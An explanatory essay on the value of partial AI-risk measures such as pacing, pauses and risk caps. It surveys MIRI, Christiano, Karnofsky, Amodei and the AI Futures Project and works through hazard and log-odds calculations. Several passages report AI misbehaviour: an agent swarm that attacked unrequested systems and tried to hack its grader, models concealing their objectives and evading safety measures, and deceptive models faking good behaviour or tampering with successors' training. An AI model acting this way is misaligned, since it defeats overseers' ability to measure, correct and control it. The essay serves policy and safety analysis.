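# The value of partial and robust actions against AI risk when no complete solution exists

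## What counts as a partial or robust action, and why is its worth disputed?

A partial action against AI risk lowers or postpones the chance of a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, or keeps choices open, without removing the danger. Examples are a one-year slowdown in AI development and a monitoring system that catches most dangerous behaviour. A decisive solution would by itself bring the risk close to zero and keep it there. Nobody has one, and people who agree on this still disagree about whether anything less is worth doing.

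The catastrophe at issue is usually loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to direct or stop AI systems. The cause researchers fear most is misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), traces the problem to generalization. Developers teach a model values in the situations that come up during training, but more capable models work in situations less and less like those. The values may not carry over, and developers cannot be sure beforehand how the model will act.

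In the summer of 2026, in what the industry calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. The damage was slight, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm with the same degree of misalignment could have done catastrophic damage.

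### The missing solution

The plainest evidence that no developer can make much more capable systems safe comes from the developers' own staff. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer. His claim is about pace and does not rule out a later solution. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, went further the same month, saying that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is not clearly on track, as Fortune (2026) reported.

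Measurement may be getting harder too. In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this passage is weak evidence on its own.

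Outside reviewers reached much the same view. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers, and the highest grade for existential safety was a D+, given to Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviewers found that the leading companies lack credible plans to control the systems they are building. The institute has taken a side in the debate, having published the 2023 open letter that called for a pause, and its grades rate companies' practices and plans, so they are only indirect evidence about whether a solution exists. But the companies would have strong commercial reasons to announce a solution if they had one, and their own researchers say they don't.

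### Buying time, lowering the risk, keeping choices open

Some partial actions delay dangerous AI so that safety work or institutions can advance. The best-known proposal of 2026 is pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI systems improve. Amodei supports pacing and says it does not mean halting technical progress. He thinks developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. A single company that is ahead of its rivals can do something similar on a smaller scale by using up its lead to slow down and work on safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, calls this "burning a lead."

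The condition in Amodei's sentence matters because delay does nothing by itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) compares two pauses that look identical from outside. Both stop dedicated research into stronger models. In the first, the lab uses all its compute (the chips and electricity that AI runs on) to serve paying customers. In the second, it moves the compute freed by the pause into safety research. Under Gan's assumptions, the lab learns about safety at half its usual rate in the first pause and slightly more than twice that usual rate in the second. The parameters are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

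Other actions lower the risk somewhat without necessarily delaying anything. Anthropic has committed to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of its models and of the processes that train them. Such a team would catch only some problems. In August 2026 Anthropic also said that it had no plan to release an internal system it called "Model 2", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding the model protects the public from any harm it might do in open use, but the model still exists, and Anthropic was not slowing development broadly.

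A partial action of this sort can be large. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has outlined a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan reports that the group expects this to cut the probability of catastrophe during the most dangerous stretch of AI development from 75 percent to about 40 percent. That would be an enormous gain, but the remaining risk would still be unacceptably high.

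Other actions narrow the spread of outcomes or keep choices open. Carlsmith's example is "building the brakes", which means making society able to stop AI development later if the evidence of danger gets stronger, whether or not society ever uses that ability. Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value". In 2026 several companies endorsed a version of these brakes. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the option to slow or pause, but only if well-resourced developers in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. The proposals also left open what would trigger a pause and what would lift it, so they are closer to a plan than to a working mechanism.

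A cap on danger is the clearest example of an action that narrows the range of risk. The AI Futures Project suggests that no company should impose more than, say, a 1 percent existential risk per month. Gan contrasts this with rules that fix the share of compute a lab must devote to safety. Those rules make the dates of progress predictable, but the danger depends on how well the safety research turns out, whereas a cap keeps the danger within its limit and lets the length of the delay vary.

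The groups overlap. For example, a pause used for safety research gains time and lowers the risk, and it may also leave open the decision about whether to resume.

### Partial is not the same as robust

A robust action does acceptably well across many plausible futures, even if it is not the best action in any of them. The idea comes from fields such as water planning. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson 2018) gives the example of Boston's water planners, who need to know whether the present reservoirs will be adequate as the climate changes. They set a standard of a 95 percent chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. Then they work out which combinations of warming and rainfall would make the reservoirs fall short, instead of trying to predict the region's climate in detail. Leaving the reservoirs alone is robust if they would meet the standard in most of the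 plausible climates.

A partial action leaves some of the danger in place, and a robust action does well enough across many possible futures. A decisive solution that worked however AI developed would be robust but not partial. An action can also be partial without being robust. One example is a rule that reserves minimum shares of a lab's compute for safety research and for customers, which slows the development of stronger models. The rule lowers the risk if safety research is productive. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan finds that the rule raises the probability of catastrophe, because the world spends longer living with dangerous systems without gaining any protection.

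Some policies are both partial and robust. In one of Gan's, the lab spends a year only on safety research, then resumes development on its original path, a year behind schedule, while still putting all its spare compute into safety. This leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe even at the lowest research productivity the policy can tolerate, compared with 75 percent in his full-speed scenario. Below that productivity, the policy no longer meets its goal, so it is robust only within a limited range.

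### Known odds and deep uncertainty

The standard way to value an action with uncertain results is to calculate its expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products. For example, a European roulette wheel has 37 slots, and a one-dollar bet on thirteen wins 35 dollars if the ball lands there. The expected value is 35 × 1/37 − 1 × 36/37, a loss of about 2.7 cents per bet.

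By this standard, a partial action is worth taking, even if it doesn't solve the problem, whenever Δp × V exceeds its cost, where Δp is how much the action lowers the probability of catastrophe and V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe. The AI Futures Project's regime has a Δp of 0.35. Even a Δp of 0.01 could justify a large expense when V includes everyone's life.

Unlike a roulette wheel, AI risk has no known odds. It is a case of deep uncertainty, which means that the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. All three are unsettled for AI risk. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent for a full-speed run. Gan compares this with a forecasting team's estimate of 25 percent for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and with surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent.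 Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. These figures refer to different events and periods, so they contradict one another less than they seem to, but there is no shared body of evidence that would bring them closer together.

The right model is just as uncertain. Nobody has measured safety productivity, the amount of risk that a given quantity of safety research removes, and most estimates of what a delay would achieve depend on it. Carlsmith points out that restraint can concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian states, and people with different values weigh those harms against extinction differently. Waiting for better information is also risky. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that neither technologists nor policymakers can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to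 do or what harm will follow, and that by the time they understand these things, it may be too late to intervene effectively.

### How hazards add up

Many of the arguments about delay use the notion of hazard: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Add up the hazard over a period and the result is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe at some point in the period is then

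P = 1 − e^(−H).

With a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, the cumulative hazard H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability of catastrophe P is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the April hazard applies only if no catastrophe happened in March. The difference is trivial over a short period but grows with time. At the same monthly hazard, ten years give an H of 1.2 and a probability of about 70 percent, while adding up the monthly hazards would give an impossible 120 percent.

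The formula also shows how reducing the hazard changes the probability. A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving the hazard throughout lowers the probability to 50 percent, not 37.5, and halving it again lowers it to about 29 percent. No finite number of halvings brings the probability to zero, so a measure can work exactly as intended and still be partial.

Slowing AI development affects two kinds of hazard differently. State hazard builds up for as long as a given situation lasts. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable system, however fast or slow the move. Gan, who takes the distinction from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, compares AI development to climbing a mountain. A climber faces some danger from weather and thin air each day spent high on the mountain, and some danger of falling on each stretch of rock.

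Suppose, with invented numbers, that the climb has ten stretches of rock with a hazard of 0.02 each, and that bad weather adds 0.01 for every day on the mountain. A party that climbs in five days faces an H of 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, which is a 22 percent chance of disaster. If it takes ten days over the same route, H rises to 0.30 and the chance to 26 percent. Even a rest day adds 0.01, because the party is still exposed to the weather.

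In symbols, with t₁, t₂ and so on for the months that the world spends at each level of AI capability, h for the state hazard per month at that level and k for the hazard of the step up to it,

H = (h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + …) + (k₁ + k₂ + …).

A slowdown lengthens the t's and leaves every k where it was. On this accounting alone, going slower can only add danger.

Preparation can reverse the result. Suppose the climbers first spend five days at base camp, where the hazard is only 0.002 a day, installing ropes and repairing equipment, which halves every later hazard. They then climb in five days. Now H is 0.01 + 0.125 = 0.135, and the chance of disaster is about 13 percent. The extra days reduce the total risk because the party spent them somewhere fairly safe and did work that lowered both kinds of danger afterwards. Safety research has the same effect in Gan's model, where knowledge gained early scales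 down the state and step hazard of every later system.

### The outcome or only its date

People still dispute whether an action that leaves the problem unsolved changes the outcome or only its date. If someone will eventually build a system that nobody can control, slowing down may do little more than delay the catastrophe. Some conclude that only a decisive solution matters, a view that runs through the 2026 dispute over pacing. Carlsmith disagrees. He holds that even limited or temporary success at restraining AI development can make a significant difference, though he also thinks that some forms of restraint could do net harm. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the comparison of AI to a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. Expected value and hazard arithmetic cannot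 decide between these positions, because both depend on an estimate of how far an action lowers the hazard that follows it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

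## Why do some hold that only a decisive solution matters?

The view that only a decisive solution matters comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. The best-known statement of this view is Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists 43 reasons for pessimism about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

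Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AI that did one enormously useful job with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, but he thinks developers are not on course for even that. In his view, nearly all the difficulty lies in getting from near-certain extinction to a real chance that anyone survives, and a project that got that far could probably push the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort. He expects that people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries to find out which ideas work, but he thinks they have neither.

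### One try, with rivals close behind

Engineers usually learn from failures, but Yudkowsky argues that this stops working once an AI is capable enough to kill everyone if its goals are wrong. He calls the first operation of such a system the "first critical try". Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but their methods must then work on a far more capable system in conditions that nobody could test safely. He expects some problems to appear only then. For example, an AI with no real chance of overpowering its developers gives them little evidence of what it would do if it had one.

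A cautious developer can't prevent a catastrophe by building only weak systems, because someone else will build a strong one. Yudkowsky guessed in 2022 that within two years of the first group becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. So he thinks the leading developer needs to use an aligned AI to perform a "pivotal act", a single very large action that prevents anyone else from building an unaligned one.

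Yudkowsky's usual example is an AI that burns every GPU (the type of chip that most AI runs on) in the world. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a rough guide to how much power an AI would need to stop rival developers. An AI able to do it could also kill everyone, so its developers would need to have aligned it already. An AI that is safe because it is weak, such as a chatbot that posts well-informed arguments on social media, would not stop the rivals. Yudkowsky concludes that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning one that would stop them but could be done by an AI too weak to be dangerous.

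This is why he sees little value in most partial measures. Suppose a company uses tools to inspect a model's internals, finds that the model is planning to kill people, and refuses to run it. In his telling, a competitor then destroys the world two years later. Detecting a dangerous plan in one model doesn't teach anyone how to build a stronger model without such plans.

### Three arguments, and what each requires

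*AGI Ruin* runs several arguments together. They are easier to judge apart, because different facts would defeat each of them.

According to the threshold argument, everyone dies below a certain level of safety, so improvements that fall short of that level are worthless. If a ditch is three metres wide, someone who can jump two metres gains nothing from training to jump two and a half. The argument applies to AI only if a misaligned system above a certain capability would kill everyone, rather than do damage that people could recover and learn from. The chance of survival must also stay close to zero until alignment is quite good, and the measure in question must leave developers short of that point.

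The last condition is hard to establish, because nobody knows where the threshold is. If the ditch is equally likely to be any width between two and four metres, the extra half-metre gives the jumper a one-in-four chance of getting across. A threshold therefore makes partial progress worthless only to someone confident that the threshold is well out of reach. Yudkowsky is confident of that, but his account also includes a range where slightly more effort cuts the risk from very high to under 5 percent. Work in that range would be extremely valuable, and developers might not know they were in it.

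The weakest-link argument is that one unsolved part of the problem can undo the rest. An AI that learned to fake good behaviour, for instance, would hide every other fault from its testers. Yudkowsky says that developers must get a number of key things right on the first critical try, and that no authority can tell them which things are key. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, has made the related complaint that other researchers' plans miss the hard parts of alignment.

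Yudkowsky also expects many safeguards to fail at about the same time, citing human evolution as evidence. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for tens of thousands of years their behaviour served that end fairly well. Then technology advanced in a fast burst, people invented contraception, and many of the links between their desires and their number of descendants broke at once. He fears that a rapid gain in AI capability would also break many of the links between what developers trained a system for and what it pursues.

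This argument requires that no part can make up for a missing one, which is doubtful for some of the parts. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, names three things that protect a developer: the ability to build new systems safely, the ability to tell how risky they are, and the ability to hold back when necessary. A developer who can hold back does not need to have solved alignment yet, so restraint can make up for slow safety research. But it can't make up for bad risk assessment, because a developer who misjudges the danger won't know when to stop.

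According to the postponement argument, holding back from building AGI only postpones the danger. Computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, so weaker and weaker groups become able to build AGI. Yudkowsky writes that if all the powerful developers hold back together, they delay the time limit for finding a solution but don't lift it, unless progress in both hardware and software stops completely worldwide.

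Delay is worthless only if someone eventually builds the dangerous system and nothing that happens in the meantime can make it less dangerous. The extra years must also count for little in themselves, although billions of people would be alive to enjoy them. Yudkowsky's remark about a hundred years and unlimited retries seems to conflict with the condition that nothing in the meantime can reduce the danger. He thinks the single try and the time limit would each be a terrible problem alone, so removing the time limit would still help. His argument is much stronger against a delay of six months than against one of fifty years.

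### MIRI's halt is also a way of buying time

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research. It turned towards policy in 2023 because it thought that alignment research would almost certainly be too slow, and because the release of ChatGPT had made politicians more willing to discuss extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares made their case to the general public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title refers to superintelligence built with anything like present methods. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a MIRI introduction that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, makes the same conditional claim and adds that governments could still avert the catastrophe if they responded aggressively enough.

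MIRI uses "aggressively enough" to mean a worldwide halt. Its governance researchers compared four courses the world might take. In the first, governments build the ability to switch off dangerous AI work and then agree internationally to halt it. In the second, the United States races to build advanced AI in a national project and uses it to control development elsewhere. In the third, AI is lightly regulated, much as it is today. In the fourth, countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. The researchers judged that every course except the halt carries an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that the halt must be worldwide because catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone, anywhere, builds superhuman AI with present methods.

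Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, describes how an international body might monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict some research under such a treaty. He concedes that verification would be difficult, partly because dangerous AI work can resemble harmless work. In its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it thinks racing to superintelligence is worse.

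But a halt doesn't solve alignment. The draft treaty would hold back superintelligence until people can develop it safely, and one of Scher's reasons for wanting a treaty is that people need time to work out how. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that humanity would use the time to make people more intelligent, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to these more capable successors. A halt is therefore a partial action. It postpones the danger, and removes it only if the halt never ends or someone uses the time to find a solution. Commenters have disagreed about whether the treaty contains a real plan for ending the halt. Its defenders reply that the international body could relax the rules once developers made credible cases for safety.

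MIRI holds that a delay must cover the whole world and last until the problem is solved, and that most proposed delays do neither. But it proposes reaching the full agreement in stages, with weaker measures first, so it does not really treat everything short of a decisive solution as worthless. Some who share its view also have a separate political concern, which is that small steps crowd out larger ones.

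### Christiano: many chances to learn, many routes to safety

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has long debated these questions with Yudkowsky, criticizes *AGI Ruin* but accepts several of its claims. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he agrees that powerful AI could well disempower humanity permanently, that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that many safety projects make no progress on the key difficulties.

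He first objects that having only one critical try doesn't mean having no useful practice. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to experiment on, he argues, and standards for understanding the inside of an AI that they can try to meet. They can also study in advance the problem of an AI that fakes good behaviour. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies, but if they succeed, they can study the problems that the faking would have hidden. He grants Yudkowsky's important point that companies can build profitable AI without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failure won't force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for science.

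Christiano also expects AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. On this view, a pivotal act is unnecessary because aligned systems could shorten the dangerous period through many smaller contributions, such as advancing alignment research, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using resources that a misaligned AI might otherwise seize to grow. He adds that any company able to burn the world's GPUs could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would rightly treat it as a threat to their existence. The researcher Andrew Critch has criticized plans for pivotal acts on similar grounds.

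Christiano answers the weakest-link argument by saying that any one of several routes might be enough. Alignment might be easier than he assumes in his own research, or one method might work where another fails. He finds evolution a weak analogy for AI training because developers can shape training deliberately, while natural selection is unplanned. He considers animal breeding a closer analogy. He thinks humans bred over generations for friendliness and obedience would quite likely be friendly and obedient at present levels of intelligence, though the breeding might fail at far higher levels.

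The argument that only a decisive solution matters depends largely on how suddenly AI improves. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023) traces many of their disputes to this question. If capabilities rise smoothly, developers can use each generation of AI to test and improve safety methods for the next. If capabilities jump, developers may go from a harmless system to a lethal one with no useful step in between.

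The record so far favours Christiano, with some reservations. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (April 2026) found that the sharp jump had not arrived, even though developers were using AI heavily in AI research. But a commenter on the assessment pointed out that danger can appear suddenly even when capability rises smoothly. One model might be too weak to deceive its testers, while a slightly better one might deceive them and then tamper with the training of its successors. Another commenter reported that Christiano now puts only a 40 percent chance on a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. The assessment also came before the summer of 2026, when, according to Amodei, AI began to advance drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors.

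### Karnofsky: success without dignity

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, offers a different kind of reply in his 2023 essay "Success without dignity". The title alludes to Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity", a gloomy post that still gives people credit for even small improvements in the odds of survival. Karnofsky estimates that even if the world handled AI badly, with no surprising breakthroughs and almost no growth in the groups worried about extinction, humanity would have more than a 10 percent chance of avoiding an AI takeover.

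Karnofsky's story has two stages. In the first, someone builds AI of roughly human ability that happens to be safe. He thinks that aligning such systems might be extremely hard or trivial, and that imperfect measures could determine whether it succeeds. Developers might train some AIs to look for faults in others, attack their own systems to expose bad behaviour, or train models partly on what happens inside them. He grants that each of these might fail.

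In the second stage, large numbers of safe AIs help deal with the unsafe ones. They might find an alignment method that works for much more capable systems, demonstrate the danger so clearly that governments impose strict standards, or repair so many security holes that even a very capable rogue AI has few systems it can break into. Any one of these could leave safe systems far outnumbering unsafe ones, which would make the unsafe ones easier to keep in check.

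Karnofsky compares safety measures to a bed net full of holes. The holes don't prove that the net is useless or that the person under it will get malaria. He expects society's handling of AI to look like a mess, but notes that the efforts that eradicated smallpox probably also looked like a mess from close up. Since luck could decide the outcome either way, every small improvement in research, monitoring or security improves the odds of a good outcome.

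This answers the claim that partial measures must be useless, but it doesn't show that they will be enough. Karnofsky calls his account vague and says others may find it wildly unrealistic. One of his reasons for hope has also weakened since 2023. The most capable models then had learned mainly by predicting human text, with very little reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Karnofsky thought this mix was favourable because rewarding an AI only for the results of long tasks can teach it to deceive its supervisors. He guessed that developers would move towards such training. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* says that by April 2026 they were spending billions of dollars on reinforcement learning environments.

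### Amodei and the AI Futures Project

The argument now concerns actual proposals. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the United States government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. Amodei took up the idea in September and again in November.

Amodei answers the postponement argument by saying that the value of a delay depends on when it comes. When people proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models were too weak to show the problems that mattered. Studying them would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could now use extra time to study these problems.

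In his November essay, Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are very large, and that people can build AI safely, with very small risks, if they make the right choices. He proposes a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and pace development more generally. To limit self-improvement, he suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model to help build the next one.

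In Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), published the next day, the AI Futures Project welcomes the essay but says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement.

The AI Futures Project favours an agreement called Plan A, which it published in July as a detailed scenario. *AI 2040* (2026) presents the plan as a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *A short summary of AI 2040* (2026) explains that work on aligning and controlling AI continues during the slowdown. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, calls joint regulation with China its linchpin.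 According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence for ever but can slow it down enough for the world to be ready when it comes. Plan A therefore accepts the postponement argument's premise that someone will eventually build superintelligence, but rejects its conclusion that delay is pointless.

Lifland would also accept MIRI's treaty, which his group calls Plan S. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the group would fall back on Plan B, in which the United States develops AI as slowly as it can without losing and also tries to slow China down.

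The main factual dispute is over how long alignment will take. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help a great deal. Lifland does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research. Both could be right, since two years of work might remove a great deal of risk and still leave nobody confident. Their views conflict when Amodei says that the right choices can make the risks very small and, as Lifland reads him, implies that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough.

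Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what China would accept. Amodei calls a pause infeasible, while Lifland thinks a deal is worth a very serious attempt. There is little evidence either way. The White House has so far only taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of a joint limit on development.

Lifland and Amodei disagree about the order of events. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. Amodei would keep developing at a slower pace while seeking safety agreements with China and maintaining export controls. They also disagree about tools. The AI Futures Project would cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. It thinks a cap is currently more promising than blocking models that pass a capability threshold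 without matching improvements in safety, partly because risk assessment is still so poor that officials would be making contested judgement calls.

Part of the disagreement is about values and would remain even if everyone agreed on all the facts. Amodei gives great weight to the benefits of AI and to the danger of authoritarian states getting it first. Lifland's overriding goal is to prevent anyone from building an AI that could end humanity until people know how to make it safe.

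The AI Futures Project estimates that larger partial measures would delay AI progress more, but still by only months. It modelled a 60-to-90-day waiting period starting in January 2027, with the generous assumption that it applies to every improvement in a model. This delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day waiting period, which would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continued gained only two or three days. These figures are medians of very wide distributions from the group's own model, so their exact values deserve little trust. But even the longest delay is far shorter than the many years the group thinks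 necessary.

Lifland thinks these steps have some value, but he agrees with MIRI that they are much too small for the problem. He calls the 14-day period non-negligible and good practice for longer ones, and he supports the outside testing and embedded evaluators that Amodei wants.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the AI companies, argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei's case assumes operational excellence and moderate caution are enough to make AI acceptably safe. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, apart from the economic and social ones, but complains that Amodei asserts the same of future systems without arguing for it. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him.

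## How much is a small improvement worth if safety needs many things to go right?

The threshold and weakest-link arguments, which make small improvements look worthless, are both simple enough to write down as probability models. In those models, a small improvement is nearly always worth something, though sometimes very little.

### A threshold in an unknown place

Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the threshold case in a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wanted to know how to choose between problems of unknown difficulty, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a concrete description of human values. In his model, each problem takes D units of work to solve, and any less achieves nothing. This matches the threshold argument, except that nobody knows D. As with the ditch of unknown width, the value of a little extra work therefore depends on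 the chance that it will be enough to reach the threshold.

To put a number on that chance, Cotton-Barratt suggests a rule for people who don't know even the order of magnitude of D. They should treat every doubling of the work as equally likely to bring success, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. If D could plausibly lie anywhere from x to y, and people have done z units of work, then

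P(success by z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x).

Suppose the problem needs between 10 and 100,000 units of work. The denominator is then ln(10,000), or 9.21. Doing 10 percent more work adds ln(1.1)/9.21, or about 1 percentage point, to the chance of success, no matter how much of that range has been covered. But 10 percent more work means 10 extra units after the first 100, and 1,000 extra units after the first 10,000.

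For AI, D would be the safety work needed before the first critical try, and z would be the work people manage to do in time. Doing a tenth more work would be well worth it if that raised the chance of survival by one percentage point.

In this model, another 10 percent of work becomes more likely to succeed the longer people have failed. Someone who has done 10,000 units without success can rule out every difficulty below that, so all the remaining probability lies between 10,000 and 100,000 units, and another 10 percent of work has about a 4 percent chance of succeeding. The chance rises only because the model treats success by 100,000 units as certain. Cotton-Barratt notes that some problems turn out to be impossible. If people had started with a 50 percent probability that the problem was impossible, the chance at this point would be about 0.8 percent. Ruling out lower difficulties also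 assumes that people would recognise a solution if they had one. With alignment they might not, since the decisive test comes only with the critical system itself.

Yudkowsky would reject this starting point, because he thinks he knows quite a lot about how hard alignment is. Suppose someone's best guess is that alignment needs a thousand times as much work as people will do in time, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. For them, 10 percent more work adds only about 0.02 percentage points to the chance of success. If they keep the same best guess but widen the standard deviation to a factor of a hundred, it adds about 0.27 points, about fourteen times as much. So a person who calls partial progress worthless has to be fairly sure how hard alignment is, as well as pessimistic about it. Cotton-Barratt's test for real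 ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty holds more than 30 percent of the probability. The narrower bell curve fails that test, with 38 percent in its middle tenfold range.

The threshold argument is stronger when a task includes a large fixed amount of work. Cotton-Barratt describes a task that combines a puzzle of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable labour. Below 1,000 units, extra work can't finish the task however easy the puzzle is. Similarly, raising spending on Covid vaccines from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced and distributed doses for billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion could have made a real difference. If making AI safe includes some large fixed job, such as rebuilding every frontier system by a slower method, a delay too short for that job may gain very little. Even then, early work can be valuable if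 it attracts more spending later.

### The bottom of the curve

Uncertainty about the threshold turns an all-or-nothing jump into a gradual rise. People in the AI debate often picture that rise as a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here p is the probability of success and x is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). The curve of p against x is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50 percent and about 0.02 when p is 2 percent.

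Adding 0.1 to the log-odds therefore raises a 50 percent chance to about 52.5 percent, but a 2 percent chance only to about 2.2 percent. Howes, in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020), points out that nearly all the change in probability happens between log-odds of −5 and 5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.7 and 99.3 percent. Howes adds that statisticians use the logistic curve mostly for mathematical convenience. Nobody has shown that the odds of surviving AI follow it.

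In "Death with Dignity", posted on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky places humanity at the far left of the curve, where doubling the chance of survival takes it "from 0% to 0%". He thinks people in that position find it hard to stay motivated and are tempted to talk themselves into schemes that can't work. So he proposes that they aim instead for what he calls dignity, measured in log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds earns one bit of dignity wherever humanity stands on the curve. A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's approval, that the title and the closing answer were April Fool's jokes and the rest was meant seriously.

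*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes this as a change of goal, from "Humanity survives this century", which is either achieved or not, to raising the log-odds of survival, which can always be improved. Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts the goal of maximising log-odds but finds the talk of dying with dignity depressing and doubts that it would help him do the work.

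The phrase "from 0% to 0%" hides small improvements by rounding. Raising the chance of survival from 2% to 2.2% would save about 16 million lives in expectation, given a world population of 8 billion. Even within MIRI, people disagreed about humanity's chances. Only five of its researchers answered a survey about a year before the post, and they put the chance of failure at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Under the most hopeful estimate, adding 0.1 to the log-odds of survival raises its probability by about 2.3 percentage points, eleven times as much as under the gloomiest.

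### Log-odds or probability?

An action with a known effect on a single probability raises the log-odds whenever it raises the probability. When effects are uncertain, though, one plan can have the higher average probability and another the higher average log-odds, as a reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out. For example, one plan might leave the chance of survival at either 0.1 percent or 1 percent, with equal likelihood, while another leaves it at exactly 0.5 percent. The first plan is slightly better for survival because its average chance is 0.55 percent. But its average log-odds correspond to a chance of only 0.32 percent, so anyone maximising log-odds would choose the second. Maximising log-odds is a flawed rule because it would also make people avoid useful information about survival, such as a free test showing which outcome the first plan would bring, since learning the answer lowers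 the average log-odds.

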